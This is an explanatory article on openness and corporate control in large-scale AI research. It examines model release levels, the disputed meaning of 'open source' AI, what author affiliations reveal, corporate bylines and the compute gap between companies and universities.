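# Openness and corporate control in large-scale AI research: authorship, dual appointments and closed publication

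## What makes AI research open, and what does an author's affiliation show?

Large-scale AI research is the building and study of artificial intelligence models that require very large amounts of data and computing power. Universities, companies, governments and non-profit groups all take part, but universities write most of the papers and companies train almost all of the leading models. Arguments over corporate control of the field concern how much of what a company builds outsiders can see and use, and who employs or funds the researchers who publish papers.

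### Language models and compute

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, so nobody has to write the model's rules by hand. "Parameters" is a slightly wider term for all the numbers that training sets, but researchers use the two words almost interchangeably. GPT-2, which OpenAI made in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. As of July 2026, it was the largest frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) whose weights anyone could download.

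Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large amount of text, and whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly. In post-training, they refine the model by giving it worked examples and rewarding good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

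Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a figure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* takes from the same assessment.

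A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Researchers train a range of smaller models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a larger model should perform before paying to train it. In 2022 the laboratory DeepMind concluded from such work that developers who double a model's size should also double its training text. It then trained a model called Chinchilla on more than four times as much text as its predecessor, Gopher, at a similar cost. Companies have a reason to keep findings like this to themselves, since they take many expensive training runs to obtain and can help a company decide how to spend its next training budget.

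### Where AI research appears

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, manuscripts that authors post publicly before peer review, mainly on the server arXiv. Journals can take months or years longer to publish the same work. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected 12,520 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category for 2021 and 44,832 for 2025. Many preprints go on to peer-reviewed conferences, which have the prestige in computer science that journals have in other fields. The best known are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, and ACL and EMNLP for language research.

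Companies also publish outside peer review. A technical report is a developer's account of its model. A system card describes the model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A blog post may announce a result with a chart of scores and little about the method. Technical reports often appear on arXiv and look much like the ordinary papers there, but no referee has asked for the details they omit.

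Because of these habits, a count of conference papers can miss the documents in which companies describe their most capable models. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the share of industry-funded papers at ten leading conferences fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own channels, and caution that the fall does not necessarily mean industry's presence has shrunk.

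In most of computer science, the first author of a paper did the largest part of the work, and the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) tested this convention on 76,749 computer science papers, using macros in the source files, the private typing shortcuts that authors carry from paper to paper, to infer who wrote what. First authors contributed most. Across all the fields in the study, last authors contributed more than middle authors and concentrated on introductions and discussions. The method detects writing, especially of equations, so it cannot measure the engineering that a large training run needs. The convention also has exceptions. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) notes that papers at the main theory conferences, such as STOC and FOCS, list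 authors alphabetically. Some company reports do the same or name the company itself as the author, so author order doesn't show who did what.

### What a developer can release

"Open" and "closed" suggest a switch with two settings. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) consider that picture a poor fit for AI, because the systems and the process of developing them are so complex. A developer can release one part of a model and withhold the next. The Model Openness Framework, a rating scheme that the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, has 17 items, by the count in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). For outside researchers these parts matter most:

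| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| A description, in a paper or technical report | Learn the method, judge the reasoning, try to build something similar |
| Evaluation results | Compare the model with others; given the test prompts and raw answers too, check the scoring |
| Access through a service | Put questions to the model and run new tests, for as long as the developer keeps that version running |
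| Weights | Keep and run a fixed copy, adapt it by further training, examine the calculations inside it |
| Training code | See the exact procedure and settings, and run them on other data |
| Training data | Search it for test questions, private text or errors; with the code and enough compute, train the model again |
| Intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Follow how an ability develops, or restart training from the middle |
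| Training logs (records of error, settings and faults during the run) | Check the reported course of training and see what went wrong |

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* points to two problems for scientists who rely on such models. The company may change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the experiment. Without access to the training data, researchers also can hardly rule out contamination, which means that the test questions were in the training data and the model's score may reflect memorization.

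Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can still use it after the developer withdraws it. But many developers release weights without training data, so researchers can't check the data for contamination (test material that the model saw in training). A fully open model also includes its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that, even with the same weights, getting identical output may depend on the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces), the software, the hardware and the settings that control randomness.

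*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) calls a system "fully closed" when no one outside the developer can access any of its components. It adds that, in the extreme case, only a select group inside the organisation knows the system exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows especially little about systems that companies use internally.

The same report also gives reasons for withholding weights. It warns that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, that users can more easily remove their safeguards, and that nobody can monitor every copy. It accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but it also recognizes the research and commercial value of open weights, above all for groups with few resources. A developer may withhold weights to prevent misuse, to protect itself from competitors, or both,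 and outside researchers lose the same access in each case.

### The dispute over the word "open"

Openness depends on licences as well as availability, because a licence may forbid what the files make possible. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observes that something can be practically open but legally closed. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), the paper behind the Linux Foundation's scheme, therefore uses "completeness" for how many of a model's parts the developer releases and "openness" for how permissive the licences are.

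The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI in October 2024 with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. Under this definition, people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a full description of the training data. The developer must also list public data and data obtainable from third parties, with where to get them, but may withhold unshareable data, such as medical records, after describing them. The definition allows this because not all raw data can be freely distributed.

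Many well-known downloadable models still do not meet the definition. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, published slides that list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing it, and Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, as examples of open-source AI. Critics call it "open washing" when a company markets such a model as open source without real transparency.

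David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a more basic objection in *Nature* in 2024. They granted that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, but argued that openness alone does not change how concentrated power is in the industry, because a few large companies still hold the computing power, the data and the main development tools. In their view, companies also use the good reputation of open-source software to promote systems that work quite differently. *When Openness Fails* (2025) analyzes this problem by separating the properties of a release from the actions it makes possible and from the effects people want. A model can have every required property, yet a given laboratory may be unable to modify it because chips cost too much or export controls bar their sale.

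This objection is more about power than usefulness. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Its members knew that many "open" releases lacked data or code, and debated the gaps, but built on the models anyway. A partial release may therefore be useful to an engineer but of little use to a scientist who needs the training data.

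### Reproducing and replicating a result

Reproducing a result means running the original code on the original data and getting the same outcome, while replicating it means testing the same claim with new data or a new implementation. Researchers have not always used the words this way, and some fields have swapped their meanings.

Reproduction catches calculation mistakes and unreported steps, but a badly designed experiment can reproduce perfectly. Replication tests whether the finding holds beyond one dataset or piece of software, but its failures are harder to interpret. If a team works only from a brief description and gets a different answer, the original claim may be false, or the description may have left out a setting the team needed.

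The Open Source Initiative's definition comes closer to a standard for replication. It requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", which is weaker than requiring an identical one. If a developer withholds some of the data, others cannot reproduce the model's training, however good the documentation.

### What an affiliation shows

An affiliation is the employer or institution that an author lists on a paper. Almost every paper includes one, so affiliations are the easiest way to measure company involvement over decades. A company affiliation usually means that the company paid the author's salary, and often that the author had access to the company's compute and needed its approval to publish. Researchers commonly sort papers into academic-only, industry-only and mixed, where mixed papers list at least one university and one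 company.

The resulting percentages are less exact than they look, because the sorting is rough. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no simple way to automate it, and four people had to look up 1,842 doubtful institutions by hand. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model, which agreed with human checking on 93% of a 100-paper test, but 16,462 of their 44,832 papers for 2025 remained unclassified. They read 50 of these and judged 62% academic and 30% mixed, though the 62% could be off by more than ten percentage points because the sample was so small. They also grouped government and military laboratories with universities. Such choices matter for OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) put it among the companies in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, whereas Gnewuch and Ruas describe it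 as a non-profit research organisation.

The mixed label also does not show where the work took place. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most current language models, lists one author under the University of Toronto, with a note that the author did the work at Google Brain. The paper therefore counts as mixed, even though the work was done at Google. Nor does the label show the proportion of company to academic authors, since a paper by twenty academics and one company engineer also counts as mixed.

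A larger problem is that researchers who list only a university affiliation may also have company funding. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found acknowledgements of industry in roughly 15–20% of academic-only papers at major machine learning conferences. It found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in three of more than 10,000 papers. Gnewuch and Ruas found acknowledgements of direct company funding in 10% of all papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2022. They counted no other kind of funding and treat their funding data as a lower bound.

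Researchers can have financial ties to companies that no single paper records. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. It found that 77 of the 149 professors whose funding it could establish had received money directly from a large technology company. When it also counted past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, 125 of 148 had some financial tie. People quote these figures as 52% and 84%, but they leave out well over 100 professors who had posted too little information to classify. If none of those professors had any tie, the shares would be 29% and 47%. A graduate fellowship from many years ago is also weak evidence of influence today.

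The most detailed study of what affiliations miss comes from social media research. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. A company employee was listed as an author on 8% of the articles. Including funding notes and declarations raised the share with a visible tie to 20%. The search found ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules in 49% of all the articles, and in 42% of those whose authors had declared no competing interests. The most common tie was past collaboration with company staff, which is a weaker connection than employment. The search probably missed many ties, because public records captured only 14% of the years of company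 funding that journal editors listed on their own CVs. The percentages may not apply to AI research, because social media researchers depend on platforms for data in a way that many AI researchers do not.

A company affiliation is good evidence that a researcher has a tie to industry, but a researcher who lists only universities may still have one. An affiliation does not prove bias. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it.

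Disclosure rules could fill some of the gap, where they exist. Bosten and Kleinberg report that ACL, the main association for language research, did not require authors to provide a conflict-of-interest statement. NeurIPS asks for much more in its *Funding Transparency Statement*, which covers grants, donated hardware and cloud computing, part-time jobs, sabbaticals at companies, and fees for lectures or advisory boards during the 36 months before submission. Its examples don't include company shares, although the phrase "financial relationships" seems to cover them. Authors supply the statement only after their paper is accepted, so it can inform readers but not referees.

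## Who writes the papers, and who trains the models?

Companies train most of the leading AI models, although universities publish far more papers. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), attributes 68% of AI publications in 2024 to academia and 11% to industry. It attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia alone.

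These figures are compatible because a paper costs far less to produce than a leading model. A doctoral student with a few rented chips can write a good paper about a company's model, but very few universities could have paid to train it. The totals also differ, with about 258,000 publications and only 95 models.

### Papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category

Maganur and Kejriwal tried to sort arXiv papers by affiliation but could not classify about a third of them, so they also estimated where those papers belonged. The percentages below are rounded and exclude papers still unclassified.

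| Papers | 2021, as sorted | 2025, as sorted | 2021, with the rest estimated | 2025, with the rest estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic-only | 5,241 (62%) | 18,335 (65%) | 8,056 (64%) | 28,541 (64%) |
| Industry-only | 729 (9%) | 2,594 (9%) | 1,131 (9%) | 3,911 (9%) |
| Mixed | 2,528 (30%) | 7,441 (26%) | 3,332 (27%) | 12,380 (28%) |
| Unclassified | 4,021 | 16,462 | none | none |

The academic-only share of 2025 papers could be anywhere from 41% to 78%, depending on how many of the year's 16,462 unclassified papers universities alone wrote. To narrow this range, Maganur and Kejriwal assumed that each year's unclassified papers divided in the same proportions as the 50 they had read.

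Universities still lead when the unsorted papers are estimated, but the apparent decline in collaboration disappears. The mixed share fell from 30% to 26% among the sorted papers, but rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, with the rest estimated. Neither change is reliable because the samples are so small. The true mixed share for 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 33%. The academic-only share could be between about 59% and 69%, so it is safe to say that universities alone wrote more than half of the papers.

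Small samples can also make growth look dramatic. In the adjusted figures, the number of industry-only papers doubled from 1,592 in 2023 to 3,263 in 2024. Nearly half of that increase comes from the hand-checked samples of 50 papers per year, in which three papers were industry-only for 2023 and seven for 2024.

About 36% of the papers of 2025 had at least one company affiliation, counting both the 9% that companies wrote alone and the mixed papers. Mixed papers were somewhat more common in computational linguistics, where much language-model research appears, than in machine learning generally.

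### Do universities and companies write together less than chance would predict?

A simple count of mixed papers can mislead when teams grow, because a larger team is more likely to include someone from each sector. The average paper in this collection had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore devised a Normalized Collaboration Index, which divides the observed share of mixed papers by the share expected if authors formed teams at random. An index of 1 means mixed papers are as common as they would be by chance, and a lower value means they are rarer.

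An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that 80% of authors are academic and 20% work in industry, and that every paper has four authors drawn at random:

- The chance that all four are academic is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41.
- The chance that all four work in industry is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.002.
- Every other team is mixed, so the expected mixed share is 1 − 0.41 − 0.002, or about 59%.

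If 30% of the real papers are mixed, the index is 0.30 ÷ 0.59, or 0.51. Random teams drawn from the same population of authors would be mixed 32% of the time if they had two members and 83% of the time if they had eight. The calculation uses the actual team sizes for each month.

Most monthly values of the index from 2021 to 2025 fell between 0.23 and 0.37. These are too low because the calculation treats every unclassified paper as not mixed. After Maganur and Kejriwal reassigned those papers, typical values rose to between 0.33 and 0.47. In December 2025 the index dropped to 0.006 because missing information left only 12 identified mixed papers among more than 3,000, and Maganur and Kejriwal treat that month as incomplete.

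Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the boom in generative AI may be reinforcing the divide between the sectors, and name unequal access to compute as a likely cause. The index gives little support for this, because it was already low in early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and has shown no sustained trend since. It rose slightly in human-computer interaction, one of three subfields they tested separately.

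Random mixing is also a weak baseline, because people tend to write with their supervisors, their students and the colleagues they see every day. Two universities on different continents would probably score far below 1 on the same test, even though no barrier between sectors separates them. A better comparison would be how often researchers at different universities, or at different companies, write together.

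The baseline also depends on a guess, because Maganur and Kejriwal did not count the academic and company authors on each mixed paper and assumed an even split. Given the team sizes they report, about 28% of all authors would then work for companies, and a random four-author team would be mixed 73% of the time. If companies supplied only a quarter of the authors on mixed papers, their share of all authors would be about 20%, and the expected figure would fall to 59%. The index would then be roughly a quarter higher for the same set of collaborations. It would probably still be below 1, but its exact value means little.

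### Papers about foundation models

The arXiv category covers all of artificial intelligence, including work unrelated to large models. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) focused on foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading machine learning and language conferences between 2022 and 2024, and identified 5,889 papers on foundation models. The share of accepted papers that were on foundation models grew from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

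Universities also lead in the count by Hao and colleagues, who attribute 4,851 papers (74%) to academia, 1,425 (22%) to industry and 239 to others, such as hospitals and independent researchers. These figures add up to 6,515, so they seem to include about 600 rejected or withdrawn papers that the team collected from ICLR for comparison.

The study assigns each paper to the first institution that its senior author lists, and has no mixed category. A paper by five company engineers and a supervising professor therefore counts as academic. If the supervisor works at Google, the paper counts as industrial, even if university students did the experiments.

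Industry's papers come from 163 companies, and academia's come from 611 institutions. Average output is similar, at 8.7 papers per company and 7.9 per academic institution, so academia leads in total papers because it has more institutions. Output varies widely among companies, however. Google and Microsoft produced the most papers of any organisation, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford.

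The projects behind accepted papers were typically small, with a median of four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most researchers train and run models. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs.

Only 13% of these papers focused on pre-training (building a foundation model from scratch). Another 36% dealt with post-training or adaptation, and 49% with inference (running a trained model). The researchers most often used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, followed by closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. In much of this literature, then, academics study or adapt models that companies have trained.

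The figure of four GPUs is uncertain, because most papers don't give a GPU count. Hao and colleagues used software to read the papers, and it found a GPU count in about 17% of them and a GPU type in 24%. In a set of 312 papers, two researchers found a GPU count in 172, but the software found one in only 116. If it missed the same proportion elsewhere, about a quarter of all the papers gave a count.

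The team also surveyed 229 first authors, who were responsible for those 312 papers. For 140 papers, it could compare the published GPU count with the author's survey answer. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 65 cases, fewer in 21 and the same number in 54. Respondents said the extra GPUs may have been used for experiments they left out of the paper. The published number often covers only the successful part of a project, so academic research appears to use less compute than it does. Even so, a project that reported four GPUs but used several times that many would still be tiny beside a frontier training run.

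Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to be cited more, although the number of GPUs alone correlated only modestly with citations. Hao and colleagues caution that reputation and professional networks probably influence the result. They also found funding information in only about 15% of papers. Of the papers that named a type of funder, roughly 85% named a government and 29% a company, with some naming both.

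### Who leads the mixed papers?

Hao and colleagues used the senior author to represent the whole paper. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* used the first author instead. It covers 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, of which 1,919 listed both a university and a company. Among these mixed papers, first authors were split evenly between academia and industry in 2010, but roughly 80% have been academics in most years since 2012.

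The study concludes that academia leads these collaborations, which is true of the writing but doesn't show who chose the question or supplied the computers. A first author who lists a university may be a doctoral student interning at a company, using its data to work on a problem that a manager there set. The same paper could count as led by academia because of its first author and as an industry paper under Hao and colleagues' rule because of its last author.

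At these two conferences, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each contributed to more than 500 of the mixed papers, while Google contributed to only 57. Eight of the ten most active academic institutions were Chinese. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how universities work with the American companies that build many of the frontier models.

### Why companies dominate the list of notable models

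The figure of 87 industry models out of 95 comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models and marks some as notable. Stanford HAI used a copy from 12 February 2026. The other eight models were five joint projects of industry and academia, two in a residual category and the single academic one. Much of the output came from a small part of industry, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba producing 42 of the 95 models.

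The exact totals are not very stable. The chapter gives 50 notable models for the United States in 2025 and 30 for China, while Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter gives 59 and 35. Epoch AI keeps adding models, including older ones, so counts for past years can change. The 26 November 2026 version of Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* includes 2026 but marks it as incomplete, so a low count for that year would not show that companies were releasing fewer models.

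How does a model become notable? According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, it must meet at least one of these conditions:

- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher.
- More than a million monthly users.
- The best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark.
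- Historical significance equivalent to these.
- Comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Several of these conditions favour companies. A large training budget is enough to qualify a model, even if the method is ordinary and nobody outside the company learns much from it. A million monthly users usually requires a commercial product. Universities might do best on citations, but a model released in 2025 had little time to collect 5,000 of them by February 2026. Epoch AI also adds the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others, so it may be missing some recent university work.

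The rules are not entirely consistent either. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the public page for the database, sets the citation threshold at 1,000 in one place. An older description of the method in Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) says that the criteria were harder to assess for models from 2020 onward and the selection became subjective. Comparisons between decades should allow for this.

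Epoch AI gives *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how performance changes as models grow, as an example of a paper its list excludes. The paper used little compute, had few citations and did not try to set a record, so it did not qualify. A university group could therefore publish a useful result about scaling every year and never appear in the count.

These biases make the list a poor guide to where new ideas come from. They matter less for finding out who trains expensive and widely used models, because the rules select for cost and use, and companies do dominate that work. The rules also don't easily explain such a wide gap between companies and universities. Universities could qualify through state-of-the-art performance on a recognised benchmark, but they seldom did.

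The share would change somewhat under a looser definition of academic involvement. Epoch AI calls a model an industry–academia collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each side, so some models it counts as purely industrial have a small share of university authors. Maganur and Kejriwal call a paper mixed if it has at least one author from each side.

Academia wrote the largest number of the 100 most-cited AI publications in each year from 2021 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number written by industry alone fell from 17 for 2021 and 19 for 2022 to six for 2024. Companies contributed to more than six of the 2024 papers, however, since Google contributed to seven. The 2024 ranking may change as citations accumulate.

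### The bylines of six landmark papers

The two definitions classify some of the best-known papers on language models differently. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying Maganur and Kejriwal's rule and Epoch AI's 30% rule to the papers' bylines.

| Paper | Authors | University affiliations | If one author is enough | If 30% is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), on the Transformer | 8 | One author, at Toronto | Mixed | Industry |
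| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) | 10 | One author, at Johns Hopkins and OpenAI | Mixed | Industry |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), on GPT-3 | 31 | The same author, at Johns Hopkins and OpenAI | Mixed | Industry |
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), on Chinchilla | 22 | None | Industry | Industry |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) | "OpenAI"; about 280 names in the full list | None | Industry | Industry |
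| *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report | "Gemini Team, Google"; more than 3,000 names in the full list | None | Industry | Industry |

A footnote in the Transformer paper says that all eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. The usual convention of listing the supervisor last therefore does not apply. The footnote also explains who proposed the central idea, who built the first models and who wrote much of the code.

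*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has ten authors. The first, Jared Kaplan, lists both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, with a university email address, and the other nine list only OpenAI. According to a footnote, which also describes what most of the others contributed, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI led the research. The paper could be classified as academic by its first author, but it would be classified as industry by its senior author and as mixed by all its affiliations.

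Kaplan is also the only person on the GPT-3 paper with a university affiliation. That affiliation alone makes a 31-author report on an OpenAI model count as a mixed paper. It also breaks an assumption behind the Normalized Collaboration Index, which treats every author as either academic or industrial. A paper Kaplan wrote alone would count as mixed, although the formula assigns single-author papers zero probability of being mixed.

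### What corporate and very long author lists do

The GPT-4 report has one name on its title page, OpenAI, and asks readers to cite the company. The individual names appear at the end, grouped by kind of work, such as pre-training, vision and deployment, with many of the leaders identified. Readers can learn more about the division of labour from this list than from an ordinary byline. Databases and reference lists keep very little of this detail, and many later papers cite the report as "Achiam et al." because Josh Achiam's name comes first alphabetically.

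The order of names on the Gemini 2.5 report has even less to do with contribution. The initials of the first authors' first names spell out a sentence that begins "Gemini models can think", so readers can't tell from the order who led the project.

There is a fair case for long author lists. Training a large model depends on people who clean data, keep thousands of chips running and write evaluation software, and under older authorship conventions many of them would have appeared only in the acknowledgements. A long list gives them public credit, but in a citation database everyone on it gets the same credit, whether they designed the training method or helped for a few weeks. Someone outside the company who wants to hire or promote one of them must rely on private references, so a researcher's reputation depends more on what colleagues and the employer are willing to confirm.

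Long author lists also distort statistics about authors. Industry-only papers in Maganur and Kejriwal's collection averaged 7.7 authors in 2025, compared with 4.8 for academic-only papers. The spread in author counts was about seven times as wide for industry-only papers, which suggests a small number of enormous teams. If a measure counts authors instead of papers, a single report with 3,000 authors has as much weight as about 630 academic-only papers of average team size.

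Responsibility is harder to divide than credit. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to accept accountability for all aspects of the work. Nobody can seriously do that for a project with hundreds or thousands of contributors. When a report has a corporate byline, the company answers for it, which is reasonable because the company controls the model and has the records. This arrangement is less helpful to a scientist who wants to ask why an experiment came out as it did, because the person who ran it may be hard to identify, may have left, or may not be free to discuss it.

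A name on the GPT-4 report's contributor list shows that the person worked on the project, but not that they agreed with everything in the report. The list includes Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised its approach to safety.

Mass authorship began earlier in particle physics than in AI. In 2015 the two largest experiments at CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. No one could vouch for all of that work either. But the authors came from hundreds of universities and laboratories, and the two teams had built separate detectors and could check their results against each other. In contrast, most contributors to a company's technical report work for the same employer, which also decides what the report may include.

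## Why has large-scale research moved to companies?

Training a leading AI model takes compute, data and skilled staff, and companies have more of all three than universities do. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson made this case in *Science* in 2023, describing how companies had taken the lead over two decades in a field the two sectors once shared fairly evenly. According to MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of their article, control of these inputs has also given companies more influence over academic papers, leading models and the standard tests of progress.

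### How compute, data and staff reinforce one another

Several leading AI companies also sell cloud computing, so their researchers can use the company's data centres free or at a reduced price, while a university has to buy or rent its chips. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one cause of the gap in computing power between companies and universities, along with limited academic funding and a shortage of engineers. A large training run divides a model among many chips, and specialists have to write the software that coordinates them and step in when hardware fails. Doctoral students, who often work alone or in small teams, rarely have such colleagues.

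Companies collect data by running their services, as Eastwood explains in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an account of the *Science* article. Data is probably the least exclusive of the three inputs, because much of the text for pre-training comes from the public web. Records of how people use a search engine or a chatbot are less accessible. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* that technical obstacles and privacy rules make company data hard to transfer to universities.

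Having one input makes it easier to get the others. Researchers who need thousands of chips join organizations that have them. Their work improves products, which attract users, who supply data and the revenue to pay for more chips and researchers. A university that buys a cluster still needs engineers to run it, and a university without one may lose the famous researcher it hired. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* argues that universities lack the compute, the data and the mix of researchers and software engineers needed to train students in large-model development.

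Other sciences divide the work more evenly. Thompson gives the example of pharmaceuticals, where universities can afford basic research, such as finding a target for a new drug, and companies pay for clinical trials. He thinks AI is harder to divide, because developers have to build each new version of ChatGPT on top of the whole existing model. This may overstate the difference, since academics routinely adapt and analyse company models, though only when companies give them enough access.

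Public spending has not kept pace with company spending. In 2021, US government agencies outside the Defense Department put $1.5 billion into academic AI research. Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone in 2019. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a March 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. That sum covers more than research, since data centres also serve customers, but a company's researchers can benefit from the same buildings and chips.

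### How far universities fell behind in compute

Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 650 notable models and picked out those whose training compute was in the top quarter for their time. Academic laboratories' share of these large models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone produced about 81%. The team left out models that were notable only for being widely used, so the result doesn't depend on counting popular products.

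Universities could have fallen this far behind without cutting their own computing. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from the early 2010s, a roughly millionfold increase over ten years. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, implies a doubling every two years, or a 32-fold increase in ten. A laboratory with a flat budget that relied on better chips would therefore have had far more compute than before and still have dropped out of the top group.

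The gap also appears in ordinary research. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as other teams. Around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. These figures measure the hardware's theoretical top speed and don't account for how long anyone used it. The sample size is also unclear. The chart's caption mentions 2,333 papers, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519 and compute estimates for 109 models. The gap is probably real, but the fivefold estimate is rough.

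The need for compute may push universities out of some subjects. Besiroglu and colleagues looked for evidence of this across the 25 largest topics in machine learning, using about 1.2 million papers. For each topic, they measured how often abstracts contained compute-related words, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and what share of papers came from academic-only teams. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the frequency of these words went with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was steeper in language modelling, at 2.76%.

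This is consistent with expensive methods driving universities away, but also with other explanations. Companies may have entered machine translation because they wanted translation products, and brought their large clusters with them. In that case, their arrival caused the rise in compute words. A topic's commercial value could also attract both large budgets and company authors. And the academic share could have fallen without academics leaving. They may have published more papers than before while companies' output grew faster, or carried on with company co-authors, which turns academic-only papers into mixed ones.

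The word list is a further weakness. Besiroglu and colleagues drew it from the abstracts of papers on models that used at least 10^19 FLOP, and it includes the names of company projects, such as "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard". Topics in which companies are active will naturally contain more of these words. The list also includes everyday words such as "size", "days" and "memory". The team reports that other reasonable lists give the same general picture. This is some reassurance about the choice of words, but it doesn't help establish the direction of cause. A better test would be a lottery in which a public computing centre gave out time at random among equally good applications. Researchers could then see whether the winners took up topics that the losers avoided.

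### Where new PhDs go

According to the *Science* article, 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Industry's hiring of AI researchers had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of research faculty had stayed about the same.

Newer figures suggest that this rise has stopped, at least for now. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada going to companies barely changed between 2022 and 2024, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, so industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. The chapter's headline describes the share as flat, but it was the number that stayed flat. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives 62.75% for 2024 because it also counts graduates who were self-employed,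 unemployed or in some other situation.

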